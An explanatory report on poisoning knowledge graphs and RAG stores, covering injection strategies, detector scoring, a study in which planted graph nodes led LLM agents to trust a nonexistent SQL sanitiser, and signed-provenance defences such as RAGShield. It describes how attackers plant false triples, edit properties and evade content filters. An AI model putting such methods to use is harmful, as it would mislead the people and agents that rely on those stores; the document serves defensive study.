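# Detecting knowledge-graph poisoning with signed provenance, outlier detection and canary queries

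## Knowledge graphs, poisoning and how a detector is scored

A knowledge graph is a database of facts, stored as entities and the named relations between them. The phrase dates back to at least 1972, but *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces its present use to 2012, when Google announced its knowledge graph. Amazon, Microsoft, LinkedIn and others later announced their own. Volunteers build some knowledge graphs in public, such as Wikidata. Companies keep others internal and use them for search, recommendations or risk assessment.

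Poisoning a knowledge graph means deliberately adding or changing entries so that its users reach false conclusions. Most users rely on the graph instead of checking facts themselves, so one false entry can spread to every answer that draws on it.

The basic unit is the triple, which states one fact in the order subject, relation, object. A toy medical graph might hold three of them:

| Subject | Relation | Object | Properties |
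|---|---|---|---|
| metformin | treats | type 2 diabetes | source: drug label; confidence: high |
| metformin | causes | nausea | source: trial report; confidence: high |
| aspirin | treats | headache | source: drug label; confidence: high |

The last column holds properties, which are named values attached to an entity or a relation. Plain triples cannot hold them. Hogan and colleagues give the example of recording which airline flies between two cities. A graph of plain triples needs an extra node for the flight, whereas a property graph can put the airline on the link itself. An attacker can also falsify properties, without adding any new entity or link to the graph.

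*Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing* (Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues, 2017) describes Hetionet, a real graph of this kind with 47,031 entities and 2,250,197 relations, built from 29 public resources. Only 755 of those relations link a compound to a disease it treats, and the team trained its prediction model on these as the known treatments. A forged "treats" link would therefore be one of more than two million relations for someone auditing the whole graph, but one of only 756 known treatments in the model's training data.

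A curated knowledge base is a store of facts or rules whose operator decides who may add or change entries. It can be quite small and need not be a graph. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested a poisoning detector on a base of 40 secure-coding rules in *Trustworthy RAG*. Curation limits who can write to the base, but does much less to limit where the facts come from. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* that even in biomedicine, where builders prefer trustworthy sources, the growing size of the graphs pushes them towards third-party datasets, which are prone to misinformation.

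### Who reads the graph

Three kinds of consumer read such a graph, and a false triple reaches each of them by a different route.

Some systems that use a knowledge graph are models trained on it. Many of these turn each entity into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar entities close together, and then answer a question by looking for the nearest match. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* presents one such model, TxGNN, which learns from a medical graph covering 17,080 diseases and proposes existing drugs for them. Adding a link to the graph can change the embeddings a lot. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues added a single false link between a drug and a target disease, and repeated this for many drugs. The share of drugs ranked among the ten most relevant to the disease rose from 1.9% to 64.3%.

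GraphRAG systems are another kind. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from passages that the system fetches from a document store; GraphRAG also fetches entities and relations from a knowledge graph. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a retriever picks out the small part of the graph that seems relevant to the question, and the system then typically gives those triples to the language model as text, together with the question. In the paper's example, adding one link between Manchester and England is enough to make a system answer "United Kingdom" when asked where the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot.

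Finally, some agents, which are language models that call tools on their own, query the graph directly. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that send a structured query to a graph database and get back the matching records. This retrieval doesn't use embeddings or similarity rankings, so defences that inspect them don't apply.

### Five injection strategies

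Suppose an attacker wants the toy graph's readers to believe that aspirin treats type 2 diabetes.

The crude method is an unauthorised write, in which the attacker adds the triple with no signature or a forged one. This works wherever the database accepts entries from anyone who can connect to it.

In an authorised false write, an attacker who is an insider or has stolen a key adds the same triple with valid credentials. The resulting record is valid in every respect except that the triple is false.

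An in-place edit changes an existing entry that was correct. For example, changing "type 2 diabetes" to "type 1 diabetes" in the first row of the table alters only one digit but makes the entry dangerously wrong. The edit adds nothing new to the graph, and the altered entry keeps its legitimate history. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues make this point about their own property edits, which changed a node that the normal pipeline had created.

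Many knowledge graphs grow by using software to extract facts from text. In source-text poisoning, the attacker plants false text for that software to process and never touches the database. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes attacks on LightRAG, an open-source GraphRAG system, and a defense against them. LightRAG prompts a language model to extract entities and relations from each chunk of a document, then merges the results into its graph. A planted document goes through the same steps as a legitimate one. In the medical case, the attacker would only need to post a fake abstract on a preprint server, and the legitimate pipeline would extract "aspirin treats type 2 diabetes" and add it to the graph.

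Structural poisoning adds links that change what a system retrieves or ranks, even if each record is authentic. In Hetionet, one of the patterns that best separated real treatments from other pairs was "this compound resembles a compound that treats the disease". Adding a link between aspirin and the diabetes drug metformin to mark them as similar would therefore tend to raise aspirin's rank as a candidate treatment for diabetes, without any link that directly lists it as one. Zhao and colleagues' attack used only entities and relations that were already in the graph, so a check for unfamiliar names would have found nothing.

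These categories overlap. Somebody with a stolen key can make an in-place edit, and a planted abstract can produce an indirect structural link instead of the direct claim. Scorpius, the text generator that Yang and colleagues built, selects its link by balancing the effect on the ranking against how well the link is concealed. Separate labels are still useful because a bad signature, an odd-looking entry and a changed answer are different traces, and few attacks leave all three.

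### Three detectors

With signed provenance, every entry carries a cryptographically signed record of who wrote it, when and from what source. Software flags entries whose signature is missing or invalid. This check confirms who wrote an entry but can't show whether the entry is true.

Outlier detection compares each entry's statistical features with those of the others and flags entries that look unusual. It needs no keys or information about the author, but it cannot detect a false fact that looks like its neighbours.

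A canary query is a question with a known correct answer. The operator asks it regularly to see whether the answer has changed. Canary queries can reveal damage however the bad data entered the graph, but only if the damage changes the answer to one of them.

### Recall, precision and rare attacks

Four counts describe what a detector did. True positives (TP) are poisoned entries that it flagged, and false negatives (FN) are poisoned entries that it missed. False positives (FP) are legitimate entries that it flagged, and true negatives (TN) are legitimate entries that it left alone. The usual scores follow:

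- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of poisoned entries that the detector flags
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of legitimate entries that it flags
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged entries that really are poisoned
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single number that is high only when both are high

In a hypothetical case, an operator receives 10,000 writes, 100 of them poisoned, and runs a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The detector flags 95 of the poisoned writes and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 legitimate ones. The reviewer gets 590 alerts, of which 95 are real, so precision is 16% and F1 is 0.28.

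The cause is simply that legitimate writes outnumber poisoned ones 99 to 1. If *p* is the poisoned share of all writes, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

On a test set where half the writes are poisoned, the same detector has a precision of 95%. To reach even 50% precision on the operator's real traffic, it would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to just under 1%. A benchmark precision figure therefore means little without knowing what share of the benchmark was poisoned. In the main test runs of Giri and colleagues, that share was about 15%.

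Accuracy, the share of all entries a detector classifies correctly, is an even worse measure. A detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate on the invented traffic. On Giri and colleagues' runs it would be about 85% accurate, which is why they treat accuracy as uninformative.

When *R* equals *F*, the formula gives a precision of *p*, so a flagged entry is no more likely to be poisoned than one picked at random. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues saw this when they had three models review their own earlier answers for unreliable data, without naming any particular threat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised concerns about 100% of the answers that rested on poisoned data and 100% of those that rested on clean data. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, both figures were 73.3%.

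A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which sessions the test counts as legitimate. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports a one-rule detector that flagged 1,879 of 1,919 sessions in which an attack on an agent's memory succeeded, and 40 of 601 in which no data leaked. Its recall was therefore 98%, with a false-positive rate of about 7%. But the 601 sessions also contained poison, which a defence had stopped. The rule does not separate attacks from ordinary benign traffic.

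### Why recall belongs to a strategy

An overall recall figure is an average over whatever attacks the testers chose. Giri and colleagues poisoned documents in four ways. They appended an instruction to override the text, appended a contradicting statement, inserted misleading qualifiers, or swapped a name or number in place. They then measured recall for each way separately and for a random mix, first on a public question set called TruthfulQA and then on the 40 secure-coding rules:

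| Attack | Recall, TruthfulQA | Recall, secure-coding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Appended instruction | 100% | 100% |
| Appended contradiction | 53.3% | 0% |
| Misleading qualifiers | 20% | 0% |
| In-place swap | 0% | 58.3% |
| Random mix | 40% | 8.3% |

The 40% recall depends on the mix of attacks as well as on the detector. Each TruthfulQA run had about 15 poisoned samples. At the measured rates, recall would have been 80% with 12 appended instructions and 3 swaps, and 20% with 3 appended instructions and 12 swaps. An attacker who knows these rates will send only swaps.

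With 15 samples the individual figures are rough (zero out of 15 is compatible with a true recall of up to 20%), and the right-hand column shows that they do not carry over between corpora. Swaps were easier to catch among the coding rules, which Giri and colleagues attribute to structured identifiers and values, because altering one creates inconsistencies between documents. Even so, precision on those swaps was 29.2%, which works out to 7 of 12 caught, with 17 false alarms on 68 clean samples. Recall on contradictions fell from about half to none. A recall figure therefore needs to be reported with the attack strategy, and preferably the corpus as well.

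### Recall is not attack success rate

Many poisoning studies report the attack success rate instead of recall. This rate is the share of attacked questions that receive the attacker's answer. Under the strict definition used by He, an attack succeeds only if the answer omits the correct value, contains the attacker's value and is not a refusal.

An attack can fail without being detected, so a low attack success rate does not show good detection. One test used five false passages for each of 150 questions about UK building regulations, with no defence switched on. The attack succeeded on 33 questions, or 22%, and failed on the other 117 although nothing had detected it. Subtracting the success rate from 100 would give a detection rate of 78% even though no detector was running.

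An attack can fail even when no detector catches it. Zhao and colleagues found that the retriever fetched at least one of their false triples for over 90% of the attacked questions. Yet on one of their two question sets, SubgraphRAG gave the false answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved a false triple. They explain that language models may discard retrieved content that conflicts with what the models learned in training. This helps protect the answer, but the false triple stays in the graph and could still mislead a model that relies more on retrieved content.

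Refusals further distort the attack success rate. A refused question counts as a failed attack, so a useless system that refuses every question gets the best possible score, zero. He's remedy is to report the refusal rate and the accuracy on clean questions next to every attack success rate.

A detector can also have high recall without preventing the attack, because recall counts the planted entries it catches, while attack success rate counts the answers the attacker changes. A detector that removes four of five planted passages has 80% recall, but the one it missed may be all the attacker needs. In He's experiment, the system retrieved the poison every time even with only one false passage per question, although attack success rose with the number of passages.

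## Direct edits to a 42-million-node code graph

In May 2026, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues described an attack on a production knowledge graph. In the attack, which they call oracle poisoning, someone with write access puts false facts into the graph, and an AI agent that queries it reasons soundly from those facts to a wrong conclusion. The graph describes a large body of software. Its roughly 42 million nodes, or entities, include functions and packages, and its links record relationships such as which function calls which. The work was part of an authorised internal security assessment, and the team also examined several defences.

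### One login for everybody

Agents reached the graph through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. In this deployment, the MCP connections shared one database session, and the database did not check what each person's role allowed. Anyone who could log in to query the graph could therefore change it. An outsider could gain the same access with an employee's cached login token. Such changes are authorised false writes because they are made through a valid login.

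According to the US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), many MCP implementations have no authentication, and those that have it often fail to separate read permission from write permission.

### Six scenarios and their budget

| Scenario | Change to the graph | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Package version | 3 nodes created | A fake package is the latest version |
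| Dependency chain | 3 nodes created | A malicious library is a normal dependency |
| Security check | 3 nodes created | The code cleans user input before using it |
| Monitoring | 4 nodes created | Security events reach the company's monitoring system |
| Code examples | 6 nodes created | Insecure code is the established pattern |
| Changed properties | 1 existing node edited | Developers have fixed a vulnerability |

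Most of the experiments use the security-check scenario, which concerns SQL injection. In this attack, someone types database commands into an input field and an unprotected program runs them. Programs guard against this with a sanitiser, a function that cleans the input first. The team added a chain of three functions to the graph, with a sanitiser in the middle that does not exist in the real code. Before the change, an agent found no such chain and answered that it could not confirm any sanitisation. Afterwards, it followed the invented chain and concluded that the code appeared to be protected.

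The five creation scenarios added 19 nodes in total, or 0.000045% of the graph, and the team deleted them all afterwards. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues put the minimum at one or two changes per objective. The scenarios used more partly because some pursued several objectives. For instance, the six code-example nodes planted three different insecure patterns. With so few changes, a canary query would reveal the attack only if it happened to cover an affected function.

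However, one change was not always enough to mislead a model. When the team pasted the graph data into the prompt as text, Gemini 2.5 Pro never accepted an invented sanitiser that had no supporting references. It accepted the sanitiser in 53.3% of trials when invented references to a code review and a penetration test supported it, and in 80% when the team added two more such references.

### What the agents accepted

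In the main experiment, each model had a tool for querying the graph and used it without being told to. The tool returned the invented chain, and the model then had to answer yes or no to whether the code prevented SQL injection. The team ran 30 trials on each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the false claim. When the team instead asked three of the models for an open-ended analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

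Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attribute this fall to hedging, since a model asked for an analysis doesn't have to commit to a verdict. A hedged answer may do less harm than a confident "yes", but it doesn't alert anyone to the planted entry. The researchers consider the yes-or-no form closer to how agents usually query such a graph.

The 100% figure also depends on counting mixed answers as trusting. Two raters sorted the answers into trusting, sceptical and mixed, and found none sceptical. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers were mixed, and the team counted them as trusting because they accepted the false premise and only added caveats. If those six are not counted as trusting, Sonnet's rate is 80% and the total is 263 of 269.

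A more serious concern is that the tool returned the same fixed records whatever the query, so the team repeated the whole experiment with a live, poisoned database. Eight models again accepted the claim every time, and Sonnet again scored 80% on the strict count. This largely resolves the concern for the main result, but the team did not repeat several of the defence tests below with a live database.

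The package scenario gave the same result, with 270 acceptances in 270 trials. The code-example scenario mostly failed. Three models accepted the planted code in 0% to 20% of trials, because they recognised it as bad practice regardless of what was in the graph. Clumsy forgeries also mostly failed. Three models always rejected a sanitiser with a suspicious name. They accepted one with a reasonable name but a telltale flaw, such as the wrong file extension, in 15% to 32% of trials. When the sanitiser had correct naming and a reference to a known security standard, they accepted it every time. The models were acting as a crude outlier detector that missed false entries if they looked normal.

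GPT-5.1 rejected the invented chain in every trial when the team pasted it into the prompt, but accepted it in every trial when it came through the tool. Testing with pasted data can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

All three companies have released newer models since. The closest later tests use other kinds of data but suggest that newer models are still easily misled. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered web search results for 90 factual questions. GPT-5.4 repeated the false value in 52.0% of the answers it gave after seeing it, Claude Sonnet 5 in 59.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 49.2% and Grok 4.6 in 48.9%.

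Those rates are lower than 100%, but many of the questions were about public facts that the models already knew. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), models that received triples from an unrelated question scored 0.551 out of 1 on questions they could already answer without the graph, and 0.006 on the rest. The study was not a poisoning experiment, because nobody chose the triples to contradict the right answer. Still, a model has no memory of whether a particular function exists in a company's private code, so questions about that code would belong to the second group.

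### Invented nodes and edited properties

Comparing saved snapshots of the graph is one way to detect tampering. Neo4j, the database behind the attacked graph, can record the history this requires. Neo4j's *Format of change events* explains that the record of an update can include the entity's state before and after the change and the user who made it.

Snapshots helped agents detect the invented sanitiser. Agents given an earlier snapshot without the node recognised it as new and flagged it as suspicious. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues report neither a catch rate nor a false-positive rate for this result. The false-positive rate matters because programmers regularly add genuine functions, which are also missing from earlier snapshots. An agent that flagged every recent function would catch the attack, but the real alert would be hard to find among the false alarms.

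Snapshots did not work against edited properties. In this test the prompt described a real function at two dates. In January it had no protection against SQL injection and no recorded review. By March its properties stated that it built its database commands safely, met a recognised standard and had passed a review by the security team. All of those March values were forged. The models saw both versions and had to judge whether the code was now protected:

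| Snapshots shown | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| March only | 30 of 30 accepted | 29 of 29 | 30 of 30 |
| January and March | 28 of 29 accepted | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Trust stayed between 96.6% and 100% even with the old values visible, because the models treated the edit as a repair. A real vulnerability fix changes the function's properties in exactly the same way, so the two snapshots of a forged repair are identical to those of a real one.

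A check that detects only whether something changed can't distinguish an attacker's change from a genuine one. Suppose an operator reviews every change to a security property, and in some period developers make 1,000 genuine changes and an attacker makes one. This check flags the attack but also raises 1,000 false alarms. Its recall and its false-positive rate among updates are both 100%, so an alert doesn't help the operator identify the attack. To do better, a check needs information from outside the two snapshots, such as who made the change or whether the underlying code also changed.

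### Closing the write path and logging what remains

The simplest defence is to make MCP sessions read-only, which prevents the attack rather than detecting it. This works equally well for every model and produces no false alarms. However, it doesn't stop attacks through other routes into the graph, such as an administrator's account or the pipeline that loads new data. It also blocks legitimate writes through MCP.

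Neo4j's *Tools*, the documentation for the company's own MCP server, describes a read-only mode that hides the writing tool from agents, but operators have to switch it on. On the same page, Neo4j advises using the writing tool only in development environments. Hiding the tool is weaker than removing the database account's write permission, because someone who obtains the account's password could bypass the MCP server and connect to the database directly. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend restricting the permission itself.

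For the write paths that remain open, an operator can log every write and look for unusual ones. The team suggests three warning signs:

- nodes that someone created in an interactive session, when the loading pipeline normally creates them
- changes to security properties outside the usual repair process
- writes at odd times or from unexpected accounts

The researchers expect that information about who created each node would have exposed all five creation scenarios, but they did not measure this. Such an alert also comes after the write, so agents can read the false entry until somebody acts on the alert.

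Neo4j's *Logging* says the query log can include the time, the text of the query and the authenticated user, but everyone who shares a login appears as the same user. By default, Neo4j starts a new log file after 20 MB and keeps seven old ones, so a busy database could delete the evidence before an investigator looks for it. Neo4j also recommends masking literal values in production to protect sensitive data. The log may then show that a query changed a function's review status but not the new value, unless the query passed that value as a separate parameter.

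The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep minimal logs or none. It recommends recording each tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved.

### Telling the model to be suspicious

The team tried several instructions. Telling the models in advance to verify all tool results independently had no measurable effect. The models acknowledged the instruction in their reasoning but still accepted the false data. In a later search study, Yang, Song and colleagues found that an instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool calls slightly reduced the use of false search results across six models, from 75.4% to 70.0%.

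A follow-up question after the model's first answer had more effect, but a generic one wasn't useful. Models asked only whether any data might be unreliable doubted clean data as often as poisoned data. The earlier figures for Claude and Gemini show this pattern, and GPT-5-mini also doubted both equally, 96.7% of the time.

When a more specific follow-up question named the invented sanitiser and raised the possibility that an attacker had planted it, the three models caught the forgery in 96.7% to 100% of trials where the data came through the tool. But the person writing that question must already suspect the right node. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues report no false-positive rate for the question, so the models might have flagged a genuine sanitiser just as often. The researchers add that the fixed tool, which returned identical records to every query, may have made the models more likely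 to flag the node once they were asked about an attack.

### Checking the graph against the source code

The most promising measured result came from a second source. The team gave three models a tool for searching the source code alongside the graph tool. The graph contained the invented sanitiser, while the code search reported that no such function existed. Each model had 10 trials:

| Model | Trusted the graph | Flagged the contradiction | Rejected the claim | Mixed |
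|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini (8 valid trials) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Trust in the graph fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%. These rates are uncertain because there were so few trials. Zero out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%, and two out of eight with anything from 3% to 65%. Sonnet's zero also depends on how one counts its four mixed answers. In the main experiment, the team counted a mixed answer as trust if it accepted the false premise. If all four did so here, Sonnet's rate would be 40%.

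The choice of second source also matters, because a missing entry is good evidence of a fake only if the source is close to complete. In an earlier test, an agent looked for the invented sanitiser in the company's work items, which are records of planned and completed tasks, and found no mention of it. The agent dismissed this because not every code change has a work item, and kept its conclusion. That was a reasonable inference from an incomplete record. Failing to find the function in the full source code would be stronger evidence, because a function that existed would be there.

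It must also be independent of the graph. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results that data-analysis agents received from their tools but left the underlying tables intact. Across 118 tasks, the success rate of agents running on a GPT model fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. When only the first result was false, retrying the task helped because the second attempt could reach clean data. When later results could also be false, agents still adopted wrong answers even after checking.

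An attacker who wants to defeat the code search would have to plant a matching function in the source code. That is much harder than writing to the graph, because code changes normally go through review and automated tests and leave a permanent history. Many knowledge graphs have no second source as good as the source code. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) studied AI security agents that had retrieved false information about software vulnerabilities. It reports that prompts to verify and retrieval from several sources both helped when stronger evidence was available, but helped less when evidence was sparse.

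The code-search test covered only an invented node. An edited property is harder to check this way, since the function does exist and the search will find it. The agent would have to read the code to work out whether it is safe. The team also did not report how often a second source contradicts a clean graph, which could happen whenever the graph lags behind changes to the code.

### Signatures and linked records

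Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose two further defences against edited properties but did not test either of them.

Signed provenance is one way to detect such edits. Each entry would carry a signed hash, a short digital fingerprint of its contents, that ties it to the code change or data load that produced it. If an attacker edited a property by hand, the hash would no longer match, and the attacker could not produce a valid new one without access to the signing key. But a system that automatically signed every change made through the shared login would sign the forged edit too. Other teams have measured signature schemes on document stores and agent memory, but not on this graph.

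The other proposal is to compare each change with linked systems. If a function's properties suddenly describe it as safe, software would look for a matching code change or work item and flag the edit if it found none. Unlike the snapshots, this check offers a way to tell a real repair from a forged one. Its accuracy would depend on how many genuine changes leave no record in the linked systems. For example, a reviewer who approves a function without altering it might update only the graph. In such cases, the agent's excuse about missing work items would be true, and the flag would be a false alarm.

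### One graph and no human readers

All the trust rates come from one deployment's data and one toolkit for building agents. The team also judged from public documentation, without testing the attack, that it could work on four other code-analysis products. Its feasibility ratings ranged from high for Sourcegraph's Cody assistant to low or moderate for JetBrains Qodana. The team left medical and supply-chain graphs for future work, so the rates may not carry over to a curated base of drug facts, for example, where a model's training covers more of the subject and the entries come from different sources.

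The in-place edit is less realistic than the other scenarios. The team reports that it modified no production data, and the snapshot comparison used property values written into a prompt. In a smaller test, with 10 trials on each of three models, the tool delivered the edited properties and trust was also 100%, but that test did not include the earlier snapshot.

Finally, the study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether people would have rejected the well-made false entries that these models accepted. A security analyst who saw the same query results, with a plausible function name and a reference to a known standard, might well have believed them too.

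## Signed documents in a government knowledge base

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues proposed signatures for the code graph but did not test them. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) tested a signing scheme on a simpler store, a collection of documents, each signed as a whole. Patil designed the scheme for public services that use RAG to answer questions about tax, benefits and legal rights. Signing each record of a graph takes more bookkeeping, and a document's signature does not automatically carry over to the facts that software extracts from it. Hashing and verification work the same way in both cases.

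The idea comes from software distribution. A poisoned document enters a knowledge base much as malicious code enters a software build, through a supplier that everyone downstream trusts. Patil adapted two standards: SLSA, which records how a software package was built, and C2PA, which attaches signed records to digital media.

### From text to signature

Suppose a tax agency publishes a page that gives the standard deduction as $15,000. RAGShield's design has five steps:

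1. **Normalise.** Software strips out whatever a reader can't see, such as zero-width characters and hidden text layers. If this removes more than 20% of the document, RAGShield blocks it. Above 5%, it raises a flag.
2. **Hash.** The software runs the remaining text through SHA-256, a function that turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing $15,000 to $15,500 produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash.
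3. **Sign.** The publisher has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The publisher joins the hash to the name of the source and the time, and signs the result with the private key. The design uses a signature scheme called Ed25519.
4. **Verify.** When the page arrives, the knowledge base normalises and hashes the text again. It then uses the public key to check the signature against that hash, the source and the time. The check fails if anyone has altered any of them or signed with a different key.
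5. **Reject or downgrade.** The knowledge base refuses a new document whose signature is missing or forged. Most government documents have no signature yet, so the design also allows weaker evidence, such as a verified web address, in exchange for a lower trust score.

Trust scores range from 1.0 for the Federal Register and the US Code down to 0.1 for unsigned material, with public comments at 0.3. When somebody asks a question, RAGShield multiplies each document's similarity to the question by its trust score (raised to an adjustable power, which Patil set to 1) and ranks the documents by the result.

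The hash covers only the normalised text, so the knowledge base must index only that text. Otherwise, an attacker could add a little hidden text after signing without breaking the signature. The publisher's signature also doesn't cover the trust score. If the system reads the score from the document's record instead of looking it up by source, an attacker could raise it without invalidating the signature.

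### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact text with this source name and timestamp, but not that the text is true or that the signer was the key's owner.

A signature check is still worth having because attackers cannot pass it by rewriting or reformatting a document. In Patil's words, "you either have a valid cryptographic attestation or you don't". Other defences examine the text, which Patil calls an arms race because attackers keep writing more convincing text. There is good evidence for the arms race. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, built a filter that screened documents for signs of poisoning. They then defeated it on all 500 poisoned documents they tried by changing only the formatting, which left the false claims intact.

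An attacker with a stolen identity can publish malicious content with valid provenance. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack in June 2026 that began with a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account. The attacker used it to publish malicious versions of at least 32 software packages, all with valid SLSA provenance. The provenance was accurate because Red Hat's own pipeline had built the packages. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports a similar attack on the software project TanStack, in which the attacker did not need to steal the maintainers' publishing credentials. The equivalent in a knowledge base is a false fact added through an authorised write.

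Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, used real Ed25519 signatures to protect a collection of 950 passages on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. They chose 30 questions that the system had answered correctly, wrote five false passages for each, and signed the enlarged collection with the publisher's valid key. The device accepted the collection, and the system then answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the attacker's answer to 14, declined to answer 15, and answered one in some other way.

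An old document can have a genuine signature and still be wrong, such as a page that gives last year's deduction. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried nine kinds of bad update, and a verifier that checked only signatures and hashes accepted six of them, including an older collection, an expired one and one signed with a revoked key. A stricter verifier also checked the version number, the expiry date, a list of revoked keys and whether the collection was built for the embedding model installed on the device. It rejected all nine and took almost the same time, about 4.5 milliseconds. An early version of the stricter verifier had a bug that let the holder of a revoked key get an update accepted by naming the current key. It accepted a signature from any key it had ever trusted but checked revocation only for the key the update named. RAGShield signs a timestamp, but its first version has no rule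 for refusing an outdated document.

### RAGShield against five kinds of attacker

Despite the government setting, Patil's corpus consisted of 500 Wikipedia passages from Natural Questions, a public set of real Google searches paired with passages. Patil added 63 attack documents and ran 200 queries. The table gives the attack success rate for each kind of attacker:

| Attacker | Documents | No defence | Signing layer only | Content checks only | Both |
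|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, no signature | 15 | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider, forged signature | 10 | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden text, valid signature | 8 | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider, valid signature | 10 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive insider | 20 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

The adaptive insider knows how RAGShield works, keeps the false text close to genuine passages and adds fake documents that support it.

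As expected, the signing layer stopped everyone without a valid key and had no effect on anyone who had one. The hidden-text documents carried valid signatures, so they passed the signature check and were caught by normalisation. The system rejects unsigned and forged documents by rule, so the zeros for those documents mainly confirm that the code works. Patil also simulated the signatures with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check a tag. This hardly affects the results, but it means the test leaves out the difficult part of a real deployment, which is issuing, protecting and revoking many agencies' keys.

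In the table, content checks alone held every attacker to 0%, so adding signatures brought no measurable improvement, which weakens the case for signing. Patil responds that content checks offer no cryptographic guarantee. That argument is fair in principle, and the reformatting attack on the other team's filter supports it, but none of the attacks in this table do.

RobustRAG, which does not use signatures, also did well. It answers from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, and it let through at most 0.5%. RAGDefender, which discards retrieved passages that lie far from the rest, let through 7.5% to 12.5%. Patil tested simplified versions of both, so the original systems might score differently.

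This evaluation also did not run a deployed language model, so the rates probably count queries for which poisoned text reached the model's context, not wrong answers. Patil separately compared the answers a model would give with and without the poison in ten examples, such as a deduction changed from $15,000 to $15,500, but judged these instead of testing them on a live system.

### The checks that stopped the insiders

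Three content checks covered the cases that signing missed. All of them use embeddings, and they run only on newly added documents:

- The contradiction check compares a new document with every authoritative one. It raises a flag if the similarity to any of them is between 0.55 and 0.92, on the theory that a false document will cover the same topic as a genuine one without being a copy.
- The corroboration check counts the existing documents with a similarity of at least 0.75 to the new one, and flags the document if there are too few. A real change of policy usually appears in several places, such as a regulation, a guidance page and an official notice.
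- The magnitude check compares the new document with the average embedding of existing documents on the topic, and flags it if the similarity is below 0.70.

None of these checks analyzes a document's claims. The contradiction check flags a document for covering the same subject as an official one, so it can also flag a genuine new guidance page. It is therefore usable only if its false-positive rate is low enough.

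Patil reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but describes no test in which legitimate new documents arrived. The confidence interval, 0% to 1.9%, is consistent with a sample of the 200 queries. The sensitivity test gives another reason to doubt the rate. Patil raised the magnitude threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 and the corroboration threshold from 0.55 to 0.90, and both the attack success rate and the false-positive rate stayed at zero. Patil attributes this to the checks backing each other up. That could explain the steady attack success rate, but a stricter threshold should flag at least a few more legitimate documents. The simplest explanation is that the checks never examined any legitimate documents, because they skip the existing corpus.

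The interval for attack success is too narrow as well. It treats the 200 queries as independent trials, but they all involved the same ten insider documents. If none of ten documents gets through, the true success rate per document could still be as high as 31%.

### Twenty numbers changed in place

Patil then looked for an attack that RAGShield would miss and found one. An insider replaced 20 existing passages with copies that had one number changed, such as 1788 to 1789. The attack succeeded on 35 of the 200 queries (17.5%), a higher rate than any attack in the main evaluation achieved with no defence.

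The content checks never ran, because the altered passages replaced old ones and counted as part of the existing corpus. Running them would probably not have helped. The altered passages had a mean similarity of 0.9964 to the originals, well above the contradiction check's upper limit of 0.92. An altered passage is also almost exactly as close to its neighbours as the original was, so the other two checks would give it much the same result as they gave the original.

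A second version of RAGShield undermines Patil's own claim that the magnitude check catches small numerical changes because they shift the embedding. It tested the claim on 2,742 passages from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Across 100 pairs of original and altered passages, the mean similarity was 0.9996, and an embedding check detected none of the alterations. In the full test, the check missed 351 of 430 attacks. The insider documents in the first evaluation must therefore have differed from genuine passages by more than a digit or two.

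The second version extracts each numerical claim together with what it refers to, such as the standard deduction for a single person, and compares the value with those in other sources. It also tracks when official figures normally change. It caught all 430 attacks, including the in-place edits. In a small test with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, poisoned passages led the model to give the false figure on all eight questions. The new check restored the correct figure on seven of them.

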